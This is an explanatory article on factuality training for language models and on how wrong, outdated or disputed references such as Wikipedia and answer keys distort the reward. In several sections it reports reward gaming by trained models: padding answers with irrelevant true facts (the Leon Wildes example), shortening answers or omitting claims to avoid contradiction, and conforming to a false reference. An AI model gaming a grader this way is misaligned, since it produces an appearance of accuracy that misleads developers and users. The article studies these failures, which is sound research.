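# Training language models for factuality when the reference is wrong, outdated or disputed

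## How factuality training checks answers against a reference

Factuality training is further training that rewards a language model for statements a checking procedure accepts as correct. The procedure compares the model's writing with a reference, which may be an encyclopedia such as Wikipedia, a set of retrieved web pages, or an answer key with one accepted answer for each question. Developers use this training because language models state falsehoods fluently and people are too slow and expensive to check millions of sentences by hand. A program can check them cheaply, but only by comparing them with other text. If that text is wrong, outdated or one side of a dispute, the training still rewards the model for agreeing with it.

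A language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a large body of writing, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights also hold the model's stored knowledge, which is anything it can state about a subject such as penicillin without looking it up.

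This first stage does not test whether answers are true. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right, but it does badly in training whenever the training text words the reply differently, because it gave that wording almost no probability. A model that spreads probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, does better in training but will sometimes name a wrong place when it writes. Other falsehoods arise because the model never learned the fact, or because the training text never contained it. Researchers call all these false statements hallucinations.

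Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a target answer. The model writes its own answers, and a grader (a program, usually another language model) compares each one with the reference and gives a verdict. A formula turns the verdict into a numerical reward, and training changes the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

### One training step

Most recent designs use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues published in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. A step begins with a question. The model generates several sampled answers to it, which differ because picking tokens involves chance. The grader reads each one beside the reference, and each gets a reward. GRPO then compares the answers with one another:

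Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here n is the number of sampled answers, rᵢ is the reward of answer i, mean is the average of the n rewards, and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. The advantage Aᵢ is how many standard deviations the reward of answer i is above or below the average. The update makes the tokens of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

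Suppose the model writes eight answers, the reward is 1 or 0, and the grader accepts three. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each rejected one −0.77. If the grader had accepted only one answer, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If the grader accepts all eight, or none, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect on the weights through its reward. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that with 1-or-0 rewards, the mean is an estimate of the model's chance of passing. *MulFeRL* (2026), a paper on training with written feedback, shows that the resulting update raises the average log-probability of the accepted answers relative to that of the rejected ones.

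Two mechanisms keep the update small. One limits how much credit a single step can gain by changing a token's probability. The other penalizes the model for drifting from its state before this training, with a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength. Neither mechanism measures whether an answer is true, and neither does the advantage. The reference affects the update only through r.

### Preference pairs checked against Wikipedia

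Tian and colleagues did all their checking before training began. They used Meta's Llama-1-7B to generate ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, then scored them with FActScore, an automatic fact-checking method. GPT-3.5 split each biography into atomic claims, statements of one fact each, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A smaller model then judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, and the biography's score was the share of supported claims.

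Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs. The higher-scoring biography in each pair counted as preferred, and the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other answer in the pair. They did the same with questions about 200 medical conditions.

Training on the preferences raised the share of correct claims in Llama-2-7B's biographies of people left out of the training to 89.5%, from 70.1% for a version trained on the sampled answers without the preferences. Errors per biography fell from 5.19 to 2.00 while correct claims rose from 12.19 to 17.06, so the improvement did not come just from making fewer claims. On the medical questions, the share of correct claims rose from 63.5% to 78.3%. A variant that used the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia also helped, but less.

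Human evaluators also checked the results, which most later work has not done. By their ratings, the accuracy of the Llama-1 biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%. But each evaluator was given the title of the Wikipedia article to check against, so the ratings can show whether the automatic grader checked claims against Wikipedia correctly, but not whether Wikipedia is right.

### Paying for each supported claim

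DPO in this form learns from a fixed batch of old answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues moved the check inside the training loop and graded new answers at every step. They used VeriScore, which extracts the verifiable claims from an answer, searches Google for evidence on each, and uses a language model to judge whether the results support it. The original program took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and judgments in parallel.

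Their reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that the search results support. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. (They also use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but skips the division by the standard deviation.)

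The reward has extra terms because models found ways around simpler ones. If only the share of supported claims counts, the safest strategy is to say very little, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty without a mistake. The 1 in the denominator already counters this, since one true claim scores 1/2 and ten score 10/11. But rewarding quantity also encouraged padding. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then added many correct facts about immigration law, each of which counted in its favour.

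The researchers ran ablations in which they switched terms on and off. The version with the first two terms and no judge had the highest share of supported claims, 74.5%, but a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 36.9% of the time. The researchers settled on a version with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. Averaged over six test sets, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1% and its supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.0, and GPT-4o preferred its answers 54.4% of the time.

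### Paying only when nothing contradicts the answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, blame much of this gaming on partial credit. (The two first authors named Chen are different people.) Their binary retrieval-augmented reward has two values:

- r = 1 if the grader finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages;
- r = 0 otherwise.

The grader, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba, checks the whole answer against eight passages at once, without splitting it into claims. One wrong date in a long, otherwise accurate answer reduces the reward to zero.

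The grader's instructions give a 1 to an answer that goes beyond the documents, as long as it does not conflict with them. An invented detail therefore passes if the documents don't cover it. Under the same instructions, "Omitting information is not a factual error", and a plain "I don't know" earns the full reward. A true statement that conflicts with a mistaken web page should fail, because the instructions treat the search results as the factual baseline.

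The headline result, a drop in the long-form hallucination rate from 76.2% to 45.8% on Qwen3-8B, comes from the biography test alone. Averaged over both long-form tests, the binary reward lowered the rate from 61.9% to 37.5%. On short questions, where the rate is the percentage of wrong answers, it fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The continuous VeriScore reward, trained for comparison, reached 40.6% on long answers and 42.3% on short ones, about three and fifteen points higher than the binary reward. The binary reward also better preserved general helpfulness as measured by AlpacaEval, where the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9, compared with 42.2 for the continuous reward.

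The trained model improved mostly by leaving things out. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about more and less famous subjects, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When made to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. It had learned which of its statements were likely to fail the check, but hardly any new facts.

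Models can also game the binary reward. In one ablation with a weak drift penalty (β = 0.001), the model started giving very short answers that contained little to contradict. Tripling β fixed this.

### Designs from 2026

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models with both the continuous and the binary reward and found much smaller gains on one of the same models. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the continuous reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. The smaller gains are probably due in part to their score, which combines the share of supported claims with the number of them. A model that improves mainly by making fewer false claims gains less on this score than on a hallucination rate.

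Their own design trains the model by imitation, without a reward. They check each step of a model's reasoning against search results and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.8. What the model learns to trust still depends on the search results, because the labels are based on them.

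In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the pull towards saying less. They first gave a reward of 1 to answers in which the judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence. This is stricter than the rule of Chen, Asai and colleagues, because an answer loses the reward for a sentence that is merely unsupported. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. To counter this, they made a checklist for each question of the points a good answer should cover, and based part of the reward on covering them. With the checklist and a small term for the judge's overall preference, 38.2% of answers were fully supported, and the number of claims per answer was 17.8. The checklists serve as a second reference, written by language models rather than people.

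*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new grader that needs the least computation. A small program picks out only the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often they occur near each other in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 for a count of zero, loses 0.1 for one to four, and gains 0.1 for twenty or more. A larger reward, usually +2 or −1, depends on whether the final answer matches an answer key. The researchers marked 700 sentences by hand to see whether the counts track truth. They found that 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, as were 81% of those with twenty or more, so the grader penalizes some true sentences and rewards some false ones. Average accuracy on five question sets still rose for all six models they tried, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 32.4% to 37.7%. Dropping either the counts or the answer key made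 the results worse.

### Which documents, and from when

| Design | Reference in training | When the check against it runs | What the test scores rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Wikipedia | Once, before training | Wikipedia, by the same method |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Google results for each claim | Live, at every step | Google results, with different checking models |
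| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Three to ten saved web pages per question | At every step, on pages fetched beforehand | Retrieved passages; answer keys for short questions |
| Luo and colleagues | Search results for each reasoning step | Once, before training | Search results |
| Wang and colleagues | Supplied documents for half the questions; checklists | At every step | Judge models and checklists |
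| Fan and colleagues | A fixed Wikipedia copy; answer keys | At every step | Answer keys; Wikipedia of April 2023 for the reasoning |

Only one of these designs consults sources that can change while training runs. The others use a saved copy or verdicts reached beforehand, mainly because searching is slow and GRPO needs a great many verdicts. Chen, Asai and colleagues took their questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and found web pages for each question by searching with what they call the ground-truth response. The responses in WildChat come from the chatbots, so a chatbot's answer apparently influenced which pages the new model's answers were checked against. Wang and colleagues provide no document for half of their training questions, and the answers to those are judged against what the paper calls "reliable world knowledge".

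The last column of the table gives reason for some caution about every result above, because models trained to satisfy a claim check over search results are then tested with a claim check over search results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model will learn the quirks of one checking system, and they used different models for training and testing to reduce it. In the biography test of Chen, Asai and colleagues, the check is stricter than the reward because the evidence must support a claim, whereas the reward also accepts claims the evidence doesn't mention. These precautions guard against a grader that misreads its evidence, but not against evidence that is wrong, because training and testing can share the same error.

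Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, have since tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including the claim-by-claim reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. None reproduced in full, and on a common set of tests almost nothing beat the untrained model by a statistically significant margin. In the original setup, their version of the claim-by-claim reward raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published gain from 25.9% to 47.1%. They could run only a tenth of the published training steps, so this is weak evidence about what the full recipe can do. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward, which suggests that the Leon Wildes problem persists in a milder form.

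In their most relevant experiment, they kept the same models but changed the reference, rechecking biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article after first checking them against web search. For the models that write long answers, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed. Passages from the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

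## Being supported by the reference and being true

A claim is supported when the reference agrees with it, and true when it accurately describes the world at the time someone makes it. When Amatya and colleagues switched the reference from web search to Wikipedia, the support for the claims in the biographies changed, but the biographies and the facts about the people in them stayed the same.

A reference can support a claim, contradict it or not cover it, and in each case the claim can be true or false. The table below uses Wikipedia as the reference. The two Seigenthaler rows refer to a hoax that stayed in Wikipedia's article on the journalist John Seigenthaler for over four months and falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations. The other real examples come from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the checking method that Tian and colleagues used.

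| Wikipedia's text | The claim is | Example | Reward that demands support | Reward that only forbids contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports it | True | The fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2020 | Gain | No loss |
| Supports it | False | Seigenthaler was involved in the assassinations | Gain | No loss |
| Contradicts it | True | Seigenthaler had nothing to do with them | Loss | Loss |
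| Contradicts it | False | Teixeira became a citizen in November 2023 | Loss | Loss |
| Does not cover it | True | The campaigner Hibo Wardere published a memoir called *Cut* | Loss | No loss |
| Does not cover it | False | An invented story about Wardere's schooldays | Loss | No loss |

Each kind of reward treats the true claim and the false claim in a pair of rows the same way. Only the reward that requires support gives credit for a supported claim. The two kinds of reward penalize the same claims except in the last pair, where the reference doesn't address the claim.

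### Claims the reference does not cover

The main term of the reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used is F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims in an answer and F is the number supported. An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 9/10, or 0.90. Adding the fact about Wardere's memoir, which is true but missing from the reference, lowers the score to 9/11, or 0.82. Adding an invented schoolday story instead lowers it by the same amount. The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues is 1 in all three cases, because it requires only that the evidence not contradict the answer. Their paper defines a correct answer more strictly, as one that the evidence fully supports, and they call the reward a "proxy for true factual correctness".

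The two rewards also give a model different reasons to omit claims. Under F/(T + 1), adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current score. A model with a score of 0.90 therefore does better to omit a claim with an 85% chance of support. Claims about little-known people have a low chance of support even when they are true, because Wikipedia has little about them. Min and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT claims about such people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the whole web, and found support for three. That is 10%, but with a sample this small the real figure could be from about 2% to 27%. The failed searches also don't prove that the other 27 claims are false.

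Under the binary reward, a model can never increase its reward by adding a claim, and sometimes loses it by doing so. But a made-up claim about an obscure person is fairly safe, because few pages could contradict it.

A claim's absence from the reference is sometimes evidence that the claim is false. An answer from Perplexity AI, a chatbot with web search, listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. Wikipedia's articles on Faye and on the film did not mention each other, so human annotators marked the claim as unsupported, and Min and colleagues classed it as contradicted by the page as a whole. This inference is reasonable where articles list full casts, but much weaker for minor details of a person's life. A grader that reads only a few retrieved passages can hardly make it.

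### Four ways support and truth come apart

An entry is wrong if it was already false when someone wrote it. For example, Wikipedia's text credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with various debut-director awards for *Kick* (2014), but the news article it cited did not support this. A table on Wikipedia correctly listed one award.

An outdated entry was true when written but is now false. The copy of Wikipedia that the FActScore program searches dates from 1 April 2023, when Rishi Sunak was the British prime minister. Sunak left office in July 2024, but the copy still supports the claim that he is prime minister.

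A claim is contested when competent or authoritative sources disagree about it. For instance, archaeologists dispute whether people had reached the Americas by 20,000 years ago. If the reference gives a single date for their arrival, it supports one side of the dispute, and training rewards the model for agreeing with that side.

The remaining source of divergence is a grader that misreads a sound reference. One of the models that Min and colleagues tested as a grader accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, although the article described him as Canadian. They attribute this to the model associating his name with a nationality. Often, though, the problem is retrieval. Of 30 wrong verdicts they examined from a ChatGPT-based grader, 70% arose because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim, and 17% because other passages distracted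 the model. In only 3% did the model misjudge the claim despite having the right passage and no such distraction.

Grader errors, disputed claims, wrong entries and outdated entries are easy to confuse in practice. For example, different Wikipedia pages gave 2008 and 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See. No authorities were arguing over the date, and one of the years was probably just wrong, but the conflict looks like a dispute. The first step in sorting a case is to compare the grader's verdict with the reference's text. If the text doesn't support the verdict, the grader erred, whatever the facts are. If it does, the next question is whether competent sources agree. If they agree and the entry is false, it was either wrong when written or has become outdated since.

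The distinction matters because the problems need different fixes. A better grader removes only the grader's own mistakes, and when the reference is wrong, it marks the wrong claim as correct more consistently than a sloppy grader would. A newer copy of Wikipedia corrects outdated entries but may introduce new errors. Neither helps with disputed claims, which have no agreed answer.

### "Verifiability, not truth"

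Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, an editor who is certain of a fact may add it only if a reliable source has already published it. Wikipedia's editors have never promised that every sentence is true. Older versions of the policy said that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth", a slogan the 2024 version keeps only in a footnote.

Wikipedia has this rule because anyone can edit the site, usually without giving a name. Editors therefore cannot establish which of them are experts, but they can establish whether a reputable newspaper or journal printed something. The Wikipedia editors' essay *Verifiability, and truth* concedes that the rule makes editing easier, since editors "pass the buck" to outsiders instead of arguing over what each believes. It says the slogan was only ever meant as a minimum condition. But it objects that the rule let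 in falsehoods that reliable sources had published, and it asks for "verifiability and truth" instead. Another editors' essay, *Verifiable but not false*, denies that the slogan ever meant indifference to truth.

Criticism from outside Wikipedia was harsher, with MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (2008) accusing the encyclopedia of redefining the word "truth". A History News Network blog post from the same year, *Wikipedia's epistemological methods*, suggested that the rule could be read as a postmodern view of truth or as a concession to how Wikipedia works. The second reading fits the policy better, because the policy offers no theory of truth and tells editors to prefer sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy.

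The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse found what he considered a serious error in a Wikipedia article on his own subject and corrected it, citing primary sources. Other editors undid his changes within minutes, according to ArtsJournal's *Wikipedia, Truth, Verifiability And 'Undue Weight'*. Wikipedia's policy tells editors to rely mainly on secondary sources and to present published views roughly in proportion to their prominence. A new finding therefore has to gain support in other publications before it can replace the old account. Until then, a model that states the finding contradicts the reference, even if the finding is true.

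Wikipedia's policy treats open disputes more carefully than a typical grader does, because it requires editors to attribute each view to whoever holds it. A model can easily lose that attribution when it restates the article. For example, Wikipedia quoted a *Guardian* writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, and Perplexity AI repeated the praise as fact. Min and colleagues' annotators marked it as unsupported, but a grader that looks for matching words could easily let it pass.

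### Trusting an encyclopedia

Don Fallis (2008) observes in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* that Wikipedia "does not directly bump up against reality". An inaccurate sentence can stay there indefinitely, whereas Linux code has to run before developers accept it, and anyone who announces a record prime number can expect others to check it.

The same contrast appears in reinforcement learning. Chen, Asai and colleagues say that the success of binary rewards in mathematics and coding inspired their own binary reward. In coding, the checker can run the program, but their grader can only compare one text with another, so their reward doesn't test the output against reality.

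Fallis nonetheless defends Wikipedia. He cites studies that found it not much less accurate than traditional encyclopedias, at least on science, and argues that it should be compared with the websites people would otherwise use. He adds that it covers more, does so faster, and serves more readers. He also points out that we seldom know who wrote an encyclopedia entry anyway, and that we trust the entry because we trust the process that produced it. Even a fairly unreliable source can be useful to readers who trust it the right amount and double-check when the stakes are high.

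*On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2009) argues that trusting the encyclopedia means treating a claim's presence there as a defeasible reason to believe it, one that other evidence can outweigh. Factuality training fails to allow for that other evidence. Magnus imagines a vandal editing the article on Ronald Reagan to describe him as the three-headed dog that guards the underworld. A reader would take this as evidence about Wikipedia, not about Reagan. Magnus writes that it would be absurd to model users as believing everything they read there, because no real user does. A grader instructed to use the retrieved text as its factual baseline behaves much like such a user. It might reject crude vandalism, but it would accept a plausible wrong date.

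So a good case for reading Wikipedia doesn't necessarily justify training on it. But Fallis's comparative point applies to training too. Anyone who rejects Wikipedia as a reference has to name a better one, and most of the candidates are web pages.

### What FActScore and SAFE measured

Min and colleagues write that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that users consider trustworthy. They deliberately measure whether that source supports a claim instead of whether the claim is "globally true". A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in its answers, excluding refusals.

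Their definition assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source's contents neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, makes the same three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. They say the method does not apply to nuanced or debatable claims, or to sources whose texts often conflict.

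Even for biographies, the first assumption doesn't always hold. Pairs of annotators checking the same answers agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on which model wrote the answers. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to claims whose support in Wikipedia was debatable. One was the claim that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article describes him as one, but the metal detector he is known for already existed.

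The study has a larger gap, which they do not discuss. They searched the web for truths missing from Wikipedia only among unsupported claims, and nobody checked whether a sample of the supported claims was true. The study therefore gives some evidence of how often true claims are penalized because Wikipedia omits them, but almost none of how often false claims are rewarded because Wikipedia is wrong, which is more worrying for training.

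In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses the web as its reference instead of an encyclopedia. It checks each claim in an answer through Google searches, much as VeriScore does. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, attributes the appeal of search to its balance of accuracy, accessibility and timeliness. But it keeps a static reference for a test that detects where a model departs from its training data. Outdated entries do no harm in that test, because answers are judged against what the model could have learned.

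Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that the FActScore annotators had already labelled from Wikipedia. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of them. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements using the whole web, and sided with SAFE in 76. This is good evidence that labels based on Wikipedia don't always match the truth, but weaker evidence that SAFE's labels do, because the researchers relied on the same kind of reference as SAFE.

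*FactAlign* (2024), a study of factuality training, instead put Wikipedia back into SAFE to save money. Its count of supported claims per answer correlated with the original SAFE's at 0.93, and its count of unsupported claims at 0.82. The researchers took this as very little change. But two checkers can pass similar numbers of claims without passing the same ones. A constant gap between their counts also doesn't affect the correlation, so this result is compatible with the twenty-point drop that Amatya and colleagues saw.

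### The conformity argument

The suspicion that factuality training teaches agreement instead of truth can be written as an argument:

1. The reward depends on the truth only through the reference.
2. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.
3. Where the reference is false, an answer that agrees with it earns more than a true one.
4. So where the reference is false, training rewards conformity, which means saying what the reference says even there.

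Premise 1 is close to correct. If two worlds had identical encyclopedias and a certain date was right in only one of them, the same answer would earn the same reward in both. However, a grader that is itself a language model has stored knowledge, which can override the passage it is given. This led to a wrong verdict in the Oboh case, but it could equally lead the grader to accept a true claim that a wrong entry contradicts. Wang and colleagues openly rely on such knowledge for the half of their questions that come without documents. It is a poor second source of truth, since the grader learned much of it from the same kinds of text as the reference. And even if truth affects the reward only through the reference, the reward still largely favors true answers when most entries are right.

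Premise 2 holds only for answers that the model actually produces. Suppose the answer key is wrong and the model writes eight answers, all of them true. Every reward is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. If one of the eight matches the wrong key instead, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO's formula, and the seven true ones get −0.38 each. Training can therefore push the model strongly toward the wrong key, but only if the model sometimes produces an answer that matches it. The drift penalty also keeps the model near its starting point, which may have been right.

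Premise 3 depends most on the design. The table below gives the reward for each way of handling a fact that is wrong in the reference. The first column of numbers is for a short question about that fact alone. In the other two columns, the fact comes up in a long answer with nine other claims, all supported by the reference.

| What the model does | Wrong answer key | F/(T + 1) | Binary, no contradiction |
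|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the falsehood | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Leaves the fact out, or says "I don't know" | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| States the truth | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

Stating the truth never scores higher than repeating the reference's falsehood, so Premise 3 holds, provided that the grader finds the wrong entry and reads it correctly. But the falsehood scores far above the alternatives only when answers are graded against an answer key. Under F/(T + 1), repeating the falsehood scores just 0.01 more than leaving the fact out, while stating the truth scores 0.08 less than leaving it out. The binary reward gives the same score for repeating the falsehood and omitting the fact. For long answers, then, training mostly pushes the model to stop contradicting the reference, which it can do by saying less. Premise 3 also doesn't clearly apply to contested claims, where nobody can say which answer is true.

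With those qualifications, the conclusion holds for the reward, but it does not follow that the trained model conforms to the reference. Suppose the reference is wrong on 3 questions in 100 (an invented figure). A model that always answers truthfully gets an average reward of 0.97, and one that always matches the reference gets 1. To get the remaining 0.03, a model has to give the particular false answers in the reference, which requires memorizing them one by one or finding a pattern that predicts them. Only experiments on trained models can show whether a model does either, and they have to examine its answers to the three questions where the reference is wrong. The truthful and conforming models give the same answers to the other 97, and a test scored against the same reference would rank the conforming model higher.

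## How often references are wrong, and in what ways

Measuring how much of Wikipedia is false would require checking a large random sample of its statements against better sources. Contradictions are easier to count because they can be found by searching Wikipedia alone, and at least one statement in each contradictory pair must be false. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) counted them in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, using CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches for contradictions and people confirm them.

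### Contradictions within Wikipedia

CLAIRE starts from a single claim and the Wikipedia paragraph it came from. At each step, the model can search the rest of Wikipedia, get an explanation of a technical term, or get a report that distinguishes people or things with similar names. An ordinary fact-checker can stop at the first passage that settles the claim, but CLAIRE instructs the model to keep searching after it finds support, because a conflicting passage may exist elsewhere. Finally, the model scores the likelihood of a contradiction from 0 to 1.

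The researchers drew 700 claims at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and a manual check confirmed 23, so nearly half of the flags were wrong. The 23 confirmed claims make up 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval corresponds to between 38 and 122 million statements.

The paper calls 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions, probably quite a few. On a set of cases chosen to be doubtful, it scored a contradicted claim higher than an uncontradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the 3.3% comes from a small sample and could be too high by chance, so a safer lower bound is closer to 1.6%.

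One of the paper's examples comes from FEVEROUS, a set of claims that annotators labelled using Wikipedia. The claim is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515. Both dates are right, and Wikipedia's text supports them. But a table in the article "Duke of Châtellerault" gives 1492 as the year the title was created, which would have made François a duke in the year of his birth. An editor probably copied the wrong date.

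A grader that retrieves the text will accept the claim, and one that retrieves the table will reject it, so the same true answer could gain or lose reward in training. A grader could also find support for a model's answer that gave 1492 as the date of the title.

Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the FEVEROUS claims labelled as supported are contradicted somewhere in Wikipedia. The rate is probably higher than for single facts because many FEVEROUS claims combine several facts. For AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have one answer each, the figure is 4.0%.

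The researchers collected 331 confirmed contradictions from Wikipedia's most important articles. Of these, 54.7% involve numbers, including 23.0% where the two figures differ by one, often a year. In one numerical contradiction, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth year as 1902, which would make him 33 or 34. Another 17.5% are logical conflicts, such as two different answers to a question that can have only one, and 10.6% come from differing definitions. The rest mostly involve the order of events or confusion between people, places and organizations.

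History had the highest rate of potential contradictions of any subject, at 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These contradictions were counted before anyone confirmed them, so the figures can't be read as error rates. They are also hard to reconcile with the overall estimate, because even technology's rate is above the 6.3% of claims that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample. They are still some evidence that history has a higher error rate than mathematics.

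### Why contradictions are not the same as errors

A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one. If ten articles give a person's correct birth year and an eleventh gives a wrong one, all eleven statements count as contradicted, but only one is false. If half of the contradicted statements were false, the 3.3% would mean that about 1.6% of Wikipedia's statements are false in a way that CLAIRE could detect.

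True statements with a false rival still matter for training, especially under the binary reward, where a single contradiction removes the whole reward. If 1.6% of true claims have such a rival, and these claims occur independently, an accurate biography with ten claims has about a 15% chance of containing at least one claim with a rival (1 − 0.984¹⁰). The real chance of losing the reward is lower, because a grader that reads eight passages will rarely find the page with the rival.

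Other errors never show up as contradictions. A false statement about a minor figure may appear in only one article, and every article may repeat an error that has spread. So the true error rate could be lower or higher than 3.3%.

Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, asked GPT-5 every day for a month to find at least one error in that day's featured article. Only 0.1% of Wikipedia articles have featured status, which requires a review for accuracy. Bayer judged that the model had found a valid error in 28 of 31 articles, and he corrected 35 errors in all (Bayer, 2025, *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*).

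The 90% in Bayer's title is a share of articles, and each featured article contains many statements. If each had 300 (a guess), 35 errors across 31 articles would be about 0.4% of all statements. The real figure is probably higher, since Bayer's prompt asked for only one error per article. He also rejected several of the errors the model reported, including a missing hyphen that was in fact present.

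The errors had quite ordinary causes:

- An apparent vandal changed the floor count of the New York skyscraper 70 Pine Street to 70 in 2020. The number stood for five years, although the article's opening called the building a 67-story skyscraper.
- A unit-conversion template rendered 5 miles as 10 kilometres.
- An article said that the Croatian peninsula of Pelješac had no roads until 1946. Its source said only that there were no roads for vehicles.

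CLAIRE would not have caught the problem with the floor count by checking the article's opening, because it searches only outside the article a claim comes from.

Bayer did not correct one likely error in Wikipedia, the statement that *People* magazine had ranked the actor Chris Pratt second among the sexiest men of 2014. *People* apparently names a winner without ranking the others, but a HuffPost article supported the statement, which is enough under Wikipedia's verifiability policy. A grader that searched the web could find the same article.

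### Errors in answer keys

An error in an answer key does more damage than an error in an encyclopedia, because only the key's answer earns a reward. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024; this is Jason Wei, not the Jerry Wei who introduced SAFE) describes the best-documented case, SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One paid trainer wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. They also required answers that would not change over time, which should keep outdated keys rare.

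They then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions, picked at random. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong, and the researchers read all 56:

| What had gone wrong | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third trainer answered incompletely | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or its key was at fault | 28 |

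The last row is 2.8% of the sample, which OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) rounds to 3%. Because the sample has only 1,000 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 4%.

Many of the 28 were cases where more than one answer was defensible, rather than plain falsehoods. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Others had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as Wikipedia and history.com do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. These cases affect a model in training in much the same way as a false reference, because a defensible answer that differs from the reference earns no reward.

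This check has the same limitation as CLAIRE, since it finds a wrong reference answer only when the third trainer disagrees with it. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If a Wikipedia article is wrong, all three trainers may have read it and given the same wrong answer.

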